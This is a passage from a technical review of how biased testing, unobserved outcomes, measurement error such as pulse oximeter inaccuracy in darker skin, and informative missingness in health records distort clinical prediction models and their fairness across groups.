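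In the last setting, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups but imply different risks, as when a heart attack causes different symptoms in women and men. A model that takes the group as an input can still rank patients correctly if clinicians weigh each symptom correctly for the patient's group but set the threshold for diagnosis too high, because they then miss only the cases with the lowest scores. If clinicians instead look for men's symptoms in everyone, they miss women whose symptoms point strongly to a heart attack, and the model no longer ranks patients correctly.

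A simulation with ten inputs and two equal groups supported this. Raising the testing threshold for the high-risk group widened both gaps. When the threshold was raised for the low-risk group instead, the AUC gap was at most 0.01 and the cross-group gap was 0.04 to 0.06, even when clinicians missed nearly all of that group's cases. To imitate the last setting, the researchers rotated one group's disease boundary away from the testing boundary, and the gaps grew as the angle increased.

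The result for the low-risk group is only partly reassuring, because a model can rank patients correctly and still predict their risks inaccurately. The simulated inputs also separated sick from healthy patients perfectly, which real inputs rarely do.

### How much testing rates differ

The same paper compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that many developers use to train medical AI. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, metabolic panels (a set of blood chemistry tests), blood cultures, chest X-rays and two other tests. This difference is disparate censorship, but the comparison did not adjust for age or illness, so it does not establish that Black patients were undertested.

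Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing similar patients in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. They studied 336,824 emergency visits at the Boston hospital (92,437 by Black patients) and 541,310 at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor (102,313 by Black patients). Before adjustment, 69.6% of White patients' visits in Boston included a blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the White patients' median age was nine years higher at both hospitals, and triage staff had rated them as more urgent on average.

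The researchers then paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The pairing also removed about four-fifths of the gap in blood counts in Boston.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in Boston (points) | Difference in Michigan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
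| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The results from the two hospitals are similar and the samples are large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect on labels is less certain. Under the multiplication formula, it depends on the ratio of the testing rates. Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures than matched White patients, so at equal true risk their recorded rate of bloodstream infection would be about 8% lower. For a condition diagnosed from a blood count, the shortfall would be under 3%. For heart damage, the recorded rate would instead be about 11% lower among White patients. Models trained on the same records could therefore underestimate risk for different groups, depending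 on the condition they predict.

These percentages assume that the missing tests would have found disease as often as the tests that were done. In Boston, Black patients had about nine fewer blood cultures per 1,000 visits than White patients. If all nine would have revealed an infection, the labels miss nine cases per 1,000 visits, a serious loss for an uncommon condition. The labels miss none if the additional cultures among White patients were precautionary and found nothing. The data cannot show how many cases were missed, because untested patients have no results.

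The matching also has limits. It kept only 51.0% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69.2% in Michigan. Triage staff may also score the same illness differently by race, although matching without the triage score gave similar results. Part of the remaining gap came from hospital admission, which was still more common among White patients after matching (37.7% versus 35.0% in Boston).

The results were different in intensive care. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, examined blood tests for lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock, in 15,601 patients with sepsis at the same Boston hospital. After adjustment for severity and other factors, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of having a lactate test on the first day. Asian and Hispanic patients, women and people with limited English showed no clear difference.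 Over the whole stay, the rate of testing did not differ significantly by race, but it was 6% lower for women, 7% higher for patients with private insurance and 70% higher for planned admissions.

Repeat tests affect labels because each test is another chance to record an abnormal value. But everyone in this study had already met a definition of sepsis that depends on tests. The study therefore measured how closely clinicians monitored patients they already suspected of having sepsis, and could not include patients whose sepsis clinicians never looked for. It also adds no new hospital to the evidence, most of which comes from Boston.

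### Training only on tested patients

If the causal model were correct, a developer with enough data could discard the untested patients, because people with the same inputs would have the same risk, tested or not. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that discarding these patients can fail badly when clinicians rely on information missing from the inputs.

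One study examined acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms change the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, but others can leave it normal. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a tube into the heart's arteries (catheterization), which they do only when they strongly suspect the syndrome.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a form of the disease that the ECG does not show. Alarming symptoms or blood tests lead doctors to catheterize 45 of those 50, along with 55 of the other 950. The disease is present in 45% of the catheterized patients and in fewer than 1% of the rest. In another group of 1,000 patients, all with abnormal ECGs, 30% have the disease, and doctors catheterize 900 of them roughly at random. A model trained only on catheterized patients would assign a 45% risk to a normal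 ECG and a 30% risk to an abnormal one, although among patients who were not catheterized, those with abnormal ECGs are at higher risk.

Schubert and colleagues found this reversal in real data. They trained three ECG models on catheterized emergency patients to predict whether doctors would open or bypass a blocked artery. Among catheterized patients, the AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770. They then used the models to predict major cardiac events within 30 days among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

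The two groups had different outcomes, so some decline was expected. But a noisy outcome pulls an AUC toward 0.5, not below it. Another experiment points more directly to the choice of label. The researchers trained models on ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, who had all had their heart arteries imaged, and varied only the form of disease used as the label. Models trained on forms that show up on the ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310.

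### The DCEM algorithm

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, proposed a way to use untested patients without declaring them healthy. Their algorithm, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), adapts a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting a model to the guesses. It works as follows:

1. Pre-training: fit a disease model to the tested patients alone.
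2. Testing model: fit a second model to all patients, which estimates from inputs and group the probability t̂ that clinicians test a given patient. This model stays fixed from here on.
3. E-step: give each patient a provisional label Q. For tested patients, Q is the test result. For untested patients, it is the disease model's current prediction, such as 0.3.
4. M-step: refit the disease model to all patients, then return to the E-step until the predictions settle.

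In the M-step, the algorithm looks for predictions ŷ that minimize the sum over patients of

$$L(Q, \hat{y}) + Q \times L(\tilde{y},\; \hat{y} \times \hat{t}),$$

where L is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label. The first term keeps each prediction near the provisional label. The second compares the recorded label with ŷ × t̂, which is the recorded risk that the causal model implies. An untested patient has a recorded label of 0, so the second term pulls the prediction down, and it pulls harder the more likely the test was.

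For an untested patient considered alone, with a provisional label of 30%, one M-step would lower the prediction to about 24% if the chance of a test was 90%, but only to about 29% if it was 10%. Tested patients with similar inputs limit the fall because their results are used to fit the same model. The naive model ranks patients too high if they belong to groups that clinicians test often, and the adjustment works against this error. It is meant to improve the ranking and does not guarantee accurate absolute risks.

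DCEM relies on the causal model's assumptions that tests are accurate, that the inputs cover everything other than group that affects both disease and testing, and that group does not affect disease once the inputs are taken into account. The second assumption fails in the ECG study, where DCEM would probably start from a reversed ranking because its first step trains only on tested patients.

The algorithm also cannot learn about patients whom clinicians never test. If t̂ is 0, the second term no longer depends on the prediction, so the model extrapolates the patient's estimate from other people. A clinic that never tests anyone under 30 provides no evidence about how common the disease is in that age group.

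Chang and Wiens first tried DCEM on simulated data, with 20,000 people each for training, tuning and testing. In their main comparison, clinicians tested a quarter of the population, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to be tested. The median AUC was 0.657 for a model trained on the usual negative labels, 0.787 for DCEM and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. The tested-only model was less dependable across different versions of the disease process, with an AUC as low as 0.623, compared with a minimum of 0.768 for DCEM. DCEM also had the smallest median difference between the groups' performance curves. At very low testing rates, every method left large differences between groups, and at high rates, training only on tested patients was enough.

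The other trial used 5,301 hospital patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset. About 90% of them had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded sepsis labels as true, then hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. DCEM's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between Black and White patients than DCEM did.

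These results are encouraging but limited. Even with complete labels, the AUC for sepsis was only 0.633, so the inputs carried little information about the outcome. In both trials, the researchers themselves hid the labels, using rules close to DCEM's assumptions. Chang and Wiens recommend evaluating the method alongside clinicians before using it in practice.

### Later methods

Several newer methods relax some of these assumptions. Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, model a series of decisions, each of which can hide the outcome. In the Boston emergency data, for example, hospital deaths are recorded only for admitted patients. The model estimates patients' risks and clinicians' admission thresholds together, and allows for clinicians knowing things that aren't in the data.

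On simulated patients with hidden outcomes, Sadhuka and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.739 for a model that labeled hidden outcomes as negative. Its predicted risks were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the other model. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, which favored it. On the real data, it estimated that clinicians sent women to intensive care at a 5.1% risk of death and men at 4.5%. Sadhuka and colleagues call this disparity small and say that the model cannot show what causes it.

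Valdrighi and colleagues use a range of plausible risks for each unlabeled person instead of guessing the hidden outcome, and train the model to do as well as possible in the worst case. In a simulated lending market, their method performed nearly as well as training with complete labels. Its protection depends on knowing something about the hidden risks, because a range of 0% to 100% is always valid but provides very little information.

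Expert judgment can supply some of the missing information. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies how to predict neurological recovery when treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable outcome. It uses ordinary performance measures for patients with clear outcomes, and for the others it relies on experts' estimates of what would have happened. These estimates add knowledge from outside the record but can be wrong.

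### Care at another hospital

An outcome can also go unrecorded because it happened outside the health system that supplied the data. As with testing, the recorded risk is the true risk multiplied by the chance that a true outcome appears in the system's data. In a Duke University dissertation, *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, Yan (2025) calls this chance observability, and calls it differential if it varies between groups. The main example is readmission within 30 days of leaving the hospital. A patient who returns to a different hospital looks the same in the data as one who stayed well.

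Linking patients' records to their insurance claims is not always feasible, so Yan estimated observability without linking them. The dissertation compared 5,564 hospital stays by patients with kidney failure at Duke's health system with 53,009 stays in North Carolina's Medicare claims, which should show readmissions to any hospital. Duke's patients differ from the state's, so Yan used 270 characteristics to estimate the probability e that a stay came from the claims and not from Duke. Yan then weighted each stay in the claims by (1 − e)/e, which gives more influence to stays that resemble Duke's. The estimated true readmission rate, based on the weighted claims, was 27.4%. The rate in Duke's records was 25.1%, or 91.6% of that estimate.

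| Patients | Readmission rate in Duke's records | Estimated true rate | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98.0% |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 83.9% |
| White, not Hispanic | 23.6% | 29.5% | 79.9% |
| Black, not Hispanic | 25.8% | 26.8% | 92.6% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57.2% |

(The two rates for Black patients imply an observed share of 96%, so the published 92.6% may be a slip.)

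A model that matched the recorded frequencies would underestimate women's readmission risk by about 5 percentage points on average and Hispanic patients' risk by about 11. The Hispanic estimate comes from 93 stays and is very uncertain, with an interval for the observed share of 31% to 84%. The difference between men and women depends heavily on the weighting. In the unweighted claims, men had a higher readmission rate than women (31.3% against 29.7%). Yan's simulations show that the method can give wrong results if the weights omit something that affects readmission and differs between the two datasets. The datasets also cover different periods, 2014 to 2018 for the claims and 2015 to 2022 for the Duke records.

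Differential observability makes it hard to decide which inputs a model should have. Living far from the hospital, for example, might have no effect on readmission but make patients more likely to be readmitted to one nearer home. A model that includes distance will then learn to give those patients lower risks. Yan simulated a variable of this kind and found that including it created a bias between groups that was absent without it. A developer who relied on a calibration check against the recorded outcomes would have chosen the biased model, because the apparent gap between groups was 0.002 with the variable and 0.366 without it.

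When patients get care in more than one health system, a phenotype rule that requires two diagnosis codes can widen the gap between groups in the share of cases found. Suppose diabetic patients in two groups each have three visits at which a doctor codes the disease, and each visit has a 90% chance of taking place in the developer's system for group A and a 60% chance for group B. A rule that requires one code finds 99.9% of cases in group A and 93.6% in group B. A rule that requires two codes finds 97.2% and 64.8%.

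A developer can instead require several visits before a patient enters the dataset. A missing diagnosis is then better evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease, because clinicians had more chances to diagnose it. This reduces information bias but introduces selection bias, because it excludes people who seldom seek care. Records may also still be incomplete, since someone who sees a Duke cardiologist every month may go to a nearer hospital in an emergency.

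## Measurement error in the inputs

The numbers a model receives about a patient can be wrong even when every label is right. A blood pressure reading depends on the size of the cuff, how anxious the patient is and whether they have just climbed the stairs, but the record usually includes only the reading. How much these errors harm a model depends mostly on whether they change after training and whether they are the same for all patients.

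### Random error and the attenuation factor

In classical measurement error, the recorded value w is the true value x plus a random error u, which averages zero and is unrelated to the true value and the outcome:

$$w = x + u.$$

Suppose an outcome y rises by β for every unit of x. A linear regression of y on w estimates the slope as the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error is unrelated to y, so the covariance is still β times the variance of x. But the variance of w is the variance of x plus the variance of the error, so

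$$\text{learned slope} = \beta \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2} = \beta \lambda.$$

The fraction λ is the attenuation factor. It is less than 1 whenever there is any error, so the learned slope is too shallow.

Suppose patients' true systolic blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg and the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The attenuation factor is 225/(225 + 100), or 0.69. If each mmHg of true pressure adds 0.04 to the log-odds of a stroke, a model trained on single readings learns a slope of about 0.028. A true difference of 20 mmHg multiplies the odds by 2.2, but the learned slope implies 1.7. (The formula is exact for linear regression. For logistic regression, which predicts log-odds, it is a close approximation when the disease is uncommon.)

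Error in one input can also inflate the estimated effects of inputs that contain no error, as *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (2021) points out. Suppose age has a standard deviation of 15 years and a correlation of 0.5 with true blood pressure, and affects strokes only through blood pressure. A model that receives exact ages and single pressure readings learns slopes of 0.025 per mmHg and 0.007 per year of age. It uses age to help estimate the true pressure behind an unreliable reading.

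### Why prediction differs from causal estimation

A shallow slope is a mistake when the goal is to estimate a treatment's effect. A drug that lowers true blood pressure by 10 mmHg lowers the log-odds by 0.40, but the learned slope implies a reduction of only 0.28. Epidemiologists therefore correct such slopes, for example by regression calibration, which replaces each recorded value with an estimate of the true one.

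For prediction, the shallow slope can be exactly right, because the model will receive readings with the same error when clinicians use it. If true values and errors follow normal distributions and the average pressure is μ, the average true pressure among patients with a reading of w is

$$E(x \mid w) = \mu + \lambda (w - \mu).$$

If the average blood pressure is 130 mmHg, patients with a reading of 160 have an average true pressure of about 151, because some of them had an unusually high reading that day. With a true slope of 0.04 per mmHg, their log-odds should be 0.04 × 20.8, or 0.83, higher than those of a patient at 130. Multiplying the learned slope of 0.0277 by the 30 mmHg difference in readings also gives 0.83. The model is therefore well calibrated, even though its slope underestimates the effect of blood pressure.

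The error does make patients harder to rank. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula for the AUC that depends on how far apart the values of cases and non-cases are and how widely they spread. For the blood pressure model, the formula gives an AUC of 0.66 with exact pressures and 0.64 with single readings.

### When measurement changes after training

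Suppose a health system trains the model on single readings, and a clinic that averages four readings per patient adopts it. If the errors are independent, averaging halves their standard deviation to 5 mmHg, so the attenuation factor at the clinic is 225/250, or 0.9. The correct slope for the clinic is 0.036, but the model still uses 0.028.

| Readings in training | Readings in use | Learned slope | Right slope in use | Predictions |
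|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | 0.028 | 0.028 | Calibrated |
| Single | Averaged | 0.028 | 0.036 | Too close to the average |
| Averaged | Single | 0.036 | 0.028 | Too extreme |
| Averaged | Averaged | 0.036 | 0.036 | Calibrated |

If a patient with a blood pressure of 130 has a 5% risk, the model predicts a risk of about 11% for a patient whose averaged reading is 160, but the actual risk is about 13%. The model underestimates the risk of the clinic's high-pressure patients even though the clinic measures blood pressure better than the health system did.

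Luijken and colleagues simulated logistic regression models with one or two inputs, covering 432 combinations of measurement error in development and use. When the error was the same in both settings, the models stayed calibrated. The researchers concluded that miscalibration comes from the difference in measurement between the two settings, not from error alone.

The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 if predictions are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close to the average. In the single-input models, when random error grew after development, the average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median calibration slope was 0.38. When random error shrank, the AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the calibration slope was 3.1. A hospital that checked only the AUC would miss this miscalibration and conclude that the model worked better there than it had during development.

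Those calibration slopes come from large errors, with standard deviations 0.5 to 2 times that of the input. The corresponding slope in the blood pressure example is 1.3. The simulated effects were also smaller when a second input stayed the same in both settings, so one changed measurement probably matters less in a model with many inputs.

Systematic errors change too. If a hospital replaces its blood pressure monitors with ones that read 5 mmHg higher, the example model overestimates everyone's odds of a stroke by about 15%. The AUC doesn't reveal this error, because the ranking of patients stays the same. Self-reported weight has a different kind of error, because heavier people tend to understate their weight by more. If people reported only 90% of the amount by which their weight exceeded 70 kilograms, someone who weighed 110 would report 106. A model trained on such reports would learn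 a slope 11% too steep for weights from a scale.

Adopting a model can change how clinicians measure its inputs. Luijken and colleagues describe doctors who know that weight is important in a model. They weigh patients they suspect have the disease and record the weight that everyone else reports. The measurement error then depends on the outcome. In one of their simulations of such error, the developers had less precise measurements for cases than for non-cases, and clinicians later measured both groups equally well. The AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.707, and the calibration slope was 1.86.

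A developer who knows how a clinic measures an input can estimate how much differences in measurement will worsen a model's predictions before using it there. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* describes a method for doing this. The method requires some knowledge of the measurement error in both the development data and the clinic's data, but a health record rarely shows whether a blood pressure was one reading or the average of four.

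### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on a fingertip, that shines red and infrared light through the skin. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen, from how much of each light the blood absorbs. Measuring saturation in blood drawn from an artery is more accurate, but clinicians do this much less often. Skin pigment also affects the light, so the oximeter can overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin. Doctors call the condition hidden or occult hypoxemia when the oximeter reading looks safe but arterial oxygen is low.

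*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) notes that researchers first published evidence of racial differences in oximeter accuracy more than three decades earlier. A 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues renewed attention to the problem. It covered 1,326 Black and 8,675 White patients, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports the study's finding that when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients.

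*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) used a broader definition of hidden hypoxemia that covered every oximeter reading of 88% or more. In 87,971 hospital encounters, the study found hidden hypoxemia in 6.9% of Black, 6.0% of Hispanic, 4.9% of Asian and 4.9% of White patients. The gap is narrower than in the 2020 study, partly because the definition includes the many patients with readings near 100%. The risk of hidden hypoxemia was 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients, so the same reading represents different risks for different groups.

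Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) looked beyond intensive care in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*. They examined 30,039 pairs of readings from general wards in US veterans' hospitals and found larger and less consistent errors in Black patients. Some data show a similar pattern by skin tone. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) defined occult hypoxemia as an oximeter reading of at least 90% with an arterial saturation below 90%. It occurred in 6.6% of observations for people with light skin, 6.2% for medium and 18.9% for dark.

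Some studies have not found that skin color affects the accuracy of pulse oximeters. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* analyzed 4,030 pairs of readings from 579 patients at one hospital, using a scale of skin color, and found no clinically significant link between color and error. Average errors across the scale differed by less than one percentage point. The study also found that skin color varied widely within each racial category, so race is a crude stand-in for it.

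A small difference in average error can matter when doctors act on a cutoff. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five oximeters that England's National Health Service supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic. At any given arterial saturation, all five gave higher readings for darker skin. The differences in average error were fairly small, but the oximeters missed low oxygen much more often in people with darker skin and gave them fewer false alarms.

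Oximeters can also read too low on average. In an intensive care study that Healio (2025) reported, they did so in every group, by 2.4 percentage points for White patients and about 1.4 for Black patients. Low readings give a margin of safety, which was smaller for Black patients.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' pulse oximeter readings would not solve the problem. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* showed that the errors in these readings also vary more, so no rule for detecting hypoxemia can perform identically in both groups. Suppose a correction removes the average error in two groups, but the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in one and 3 in the other. Among patients with a true saturation of 86%, 2% of the first group and 9% of the second will still have a reading of 90% or more.

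Most of the hospital studies are weakened by including only patients from whom clinicians drew arterial blood. In Wong and colleagues' data, clinicians did so in 5.6% of encounters with White patients and 2.8% of those with Black patients. Part of this gap may arise because some hospitals supplied data from every ward and others only from intensive care. Laboratory studies avoid the problem by lowering volunteers' blood oxygen and testing all of them, and they too suggest that some oximeters are less accurate in people with darker skin, especially at low saturations.

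### From the oximeter to scores and models

Oximeter errors reach AI models directly, when the readings are inputs, and indirectly, through severity scores. One common score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. Its respiratory part normally requires an arterial blood test. *Prognostic Accuracy of SpO2-based Respiratory Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* found that a version based on oximeter readings predicted deaths in hospital at least acceptably well among emergency patients with suspected infection. The study could not check whether skin pigment affected the readings. If an oximeter reads too high, the patient's score can be too low, and a model that uses the score is exposed to that error even if the oximeter reading is not one of its inputs.

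Wong and colleagues found that Black patients with hidden hypoxemia had an average SOFA score of 4.98 when clinicians drew their blood, slightly better than the 5.26 of other Black patients. A day later their average was 8.17, against 7.26 for the others. Those with hidden hypoxemia also died in hospital more often (20.6% against 14.7%), and the gap was larger among White patients (26.1% against 15.0%).

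These figures do not show how much harm the oximeter's errors did. Most of the comparison patients had enough oxygen, so the difference combines the effect of low oxygen with the effect of failing to detect it. A fairer comparison would be with patients whose low oxygen the oximeter detected. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that occult hypoxemia is probably more common in Black patients but that the evidence is insufficient to say whether its clinical consequences are unequal.

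Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, warn that AI models may pass on and amplify errors from oximeters. A direct test used 163,396 pairs of nearly simultaneous oximeter and arterial readings. Models given the arterial values generally predicted deaths and organ failure better than models given the oximeter values. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the share of deaths correctly predicted was modestly lower with oximeter values (59%) than with arterial values (63%).

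Models can also predict a patient's race from oximeter readings. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, trained models to tell Black from White intensive care patients, using 844 patients from each group matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity. The AUC was 0.72 when the models used heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and 0.60 when arterial oxygen values replaced the oximeter readings.

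If a model can infer race, the choice of label affects whether this helps or harms patients. When the label is death, the model may learn that a pulse oximeter reading of 94% indicates greater risk in a Black patient, which partly corrects for the oximeter's overestimate of oxygen saturation. But when the label itself comes from the oximeter, such as a saturation below 90%, it shares the input's error, and the model learns to underestimate how often Black patients have low oxygen.

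### Regulation of pulse oximeters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a safety warning about oximeter accuracy in February 2021 and proposed stricter testing in January 2025. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test a new device on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. It also recommends that the average error differ between any two groups by less than 3.5 percentage points when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA also asked makers of oximeters already on the market to test them for unequal performance.

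In late 2026, the FDA's oximeter guidance was still a draft, and it would not be binding even if finalized. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed an oximeter guidance. In the plans for the next fiscal year, which the FDA published on October 1, 2026, finalizing the guidance was a second-tier priority, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

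Better oximeters would help patients but would not correct the readings already in health records. They would also change the inputs to existing models. A model that had learned to treat a reading of 94% as a sign of higher risk in patients with darker skin than in other patients would overestimate their risk once the readings became accurate.

### Thermometers and blood pressure cuffs

Forehead thermometers, which estimate temperature from infrared radiation, have a similar problem. They have significantly lower odds than oral thermometers of detecting a fever in Black patients, but not in White patients. This is stronger evidence of device error than a difference in recorded fever rates between groups, because it compares two instruments within each group. A sepsis model that uses temperature could therefore miss a warning sign more often in Black patients, and the size of the effect would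 depend on which thermometer each ward uses.

Blood pressure cuffs are also a plausible source of error, since they are hard to use accurately on people with a high body mass index. But Velichkovska and colleagues found little sign that cuffs add information about race. Models distinguished Black from White patients about equally well using cuff readings (AUC 0.64) and readings from a line inside an artery (AUC 0.63). This comparison does not show that the cuffs were accurate or test for errors related to body size.

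### Neural networks and other flexible models

A more flexible model cannot recover a patient's true blood pressure from one unreliable reading. At best, it learns the average outcome among patients with the same recorded inputs. When the true relationship is a straight line, the attenuated slope already gives that average.

The difference appears when the true relationship is not a straight line. Suppose the risk of a complication jumps from 5% to 15% at a true pressure of 140 mmHg. With the single readings from the earlier example, the risk is about 5% among patients with a reading of 120, 10% at 145 and 14% at 160. A flexible model learns this gradual rise, and a simple logistic regression fits it less closely. Neither model's curve shows the jump, so a doctor who used it to look for a treatment threshold would be misled.

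Flexible models can also combine inputs in ways that a simple regression cannot. A network that receives every blood pressure reading from a hospital stay can average out some of the random error. It may also learn to correct for high readings from one ward, but this correction stops helping when the ward replaces its monitors.

The measured advantages are small or hard to interpret. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* used oximeter readings to estimate the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood. A neural network's typical error was 88.7 mmHg for Black patients and 84.6 for White patients, compared with 91.1 and 88.3 for linear regression. The network was more accurate for both groups, but the gap between them was slightly wider than with linear regression.

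In Velichkovska and colleagues' study, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, identified race from all the vital signs with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.61 for logistic regression. But logistic regression reached 0.73 with only heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings. Its poor result with more inputs may therefore reflect how the researchers fitted it rather than a limit on what a regression can learn.

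It is still uncertain how badly a large neural network fails when measurement changes. Luijken and colleagues' simulations covered only logistic regression with one or two inputs. A network with hundreds of inputs might lose little performance if the measurement of one input changes, because others carry similar information. But it might lose more than a regression would if it had learned patterns specific to the old devices.

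## Missing inputs that reflect clinical decisions

Most values that a health record could hold are blank. A clinician who thinks a patient doesn't need a test usually doesn't order it, so a missing result contains information about the patient. A model can learn to use that information, but it then depends on clinicians continuing to order tests in the same way.

### Visits and measurements

A value enters a record only if a patient has a visit and a clinician chooses to measure it. Sick people tend to see doctors more often, so records contain more readings from periods of illness, although poor access to care can keep some of the sickest people away. At each visit, clinicians measure mainly what they suspect is abnormal. Among All of Us participants with at least one blood glucose result, clinicians measured the median patient's glucose at only 9.1% of outpatient visits. Researchers often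 call both effects informative presence, but *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (Yang, Shi and Mukherjee, 2026) uses that term only for visits and calls the choice of what to measure informative observation.

Correcting for only one of the two effects can make a study's estimates worse. Yang and colleagues compared 20 existing statistical methods on simulated records. Methods that adjusted only for irregular visits assumed that every visit produces a measurement, so they could be more biased than methods that ignored both effects. The simulations tested estimates of associations, such as that between neighborhood socioeconomic status and residents' blood tests, but not predictions for individual patients.

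Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that for many laboratory tests, the timing of the request predicted three-year mortality better than the result did, according to *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025). A plausible reason is that a blood test ordered at three in the morning suggests that a clinician was urgently worried about the patient, even if the result is normal.

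Test results mattered more in a later study of 23,426 intensive care patients in Boston. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict death within the next 12 hours. A model given only the number of measurements and the number of hours without one had an AUC of 0.76. A model given the measured values reached 0.85, and adding the counts raised it only to 0.86. In intensive care, where staff measure almost everything often, the values seem to contain most of the predictive information in the counts.

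### How often clinicians measure different groups

Shi and colleagues also compared how often staff recorded measurements for different groups in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They adjusted for a severity score and other characteristics, including age and sex.

| Average number in the first 24 hours | White patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
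| Heart rate readings | 31.1 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Hematocrit tests (share of red cells in blood) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.48 |

Black and Hispanic patients had about 4% to 5% fewer blood pressure readings and 10% fewer hematocrit tests than White patients. Other laboratory tests showed no consistent pattern by race. Age made a larger difference. Patients over 65 had an average of 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30, but the older patients had fewer laboratory tests.

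These gaps do not prove that staff were biased, because a severity score leaves out much of what clinicians see at the bedside. Every patient also had a line in an artery, which usually measures blood pressure continuously, so the counts may partly reflect how often staff saved a reading. The data come from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and practice may have changed since.

Clinicians also give questionnaires to some patients more often than to others. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch team whose model was at risk of bias for this reason when it used suicide prevention questionnaires as inputs.

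### A model that uses only the presence of a test

Suppose clinicians at hospital A order a lactate test for 30% of patients, mostly those who look seriously ill. Of the tested patients, 20% die, and of the others, 4% die. Overall mortality is

$$0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.04 = 0.088, \text{ or } 8.8\%.$$

A model whose only input is whether the test took place predicts 20% for tested patients and 4% for the rest. Hospital B has the same kinds of patients but tests everyone on arrival.

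| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients tested | 30% | 100% |
| Predicted risk | 20% if tested, 4% if not | 20% for everyone |
| Actual average risk | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

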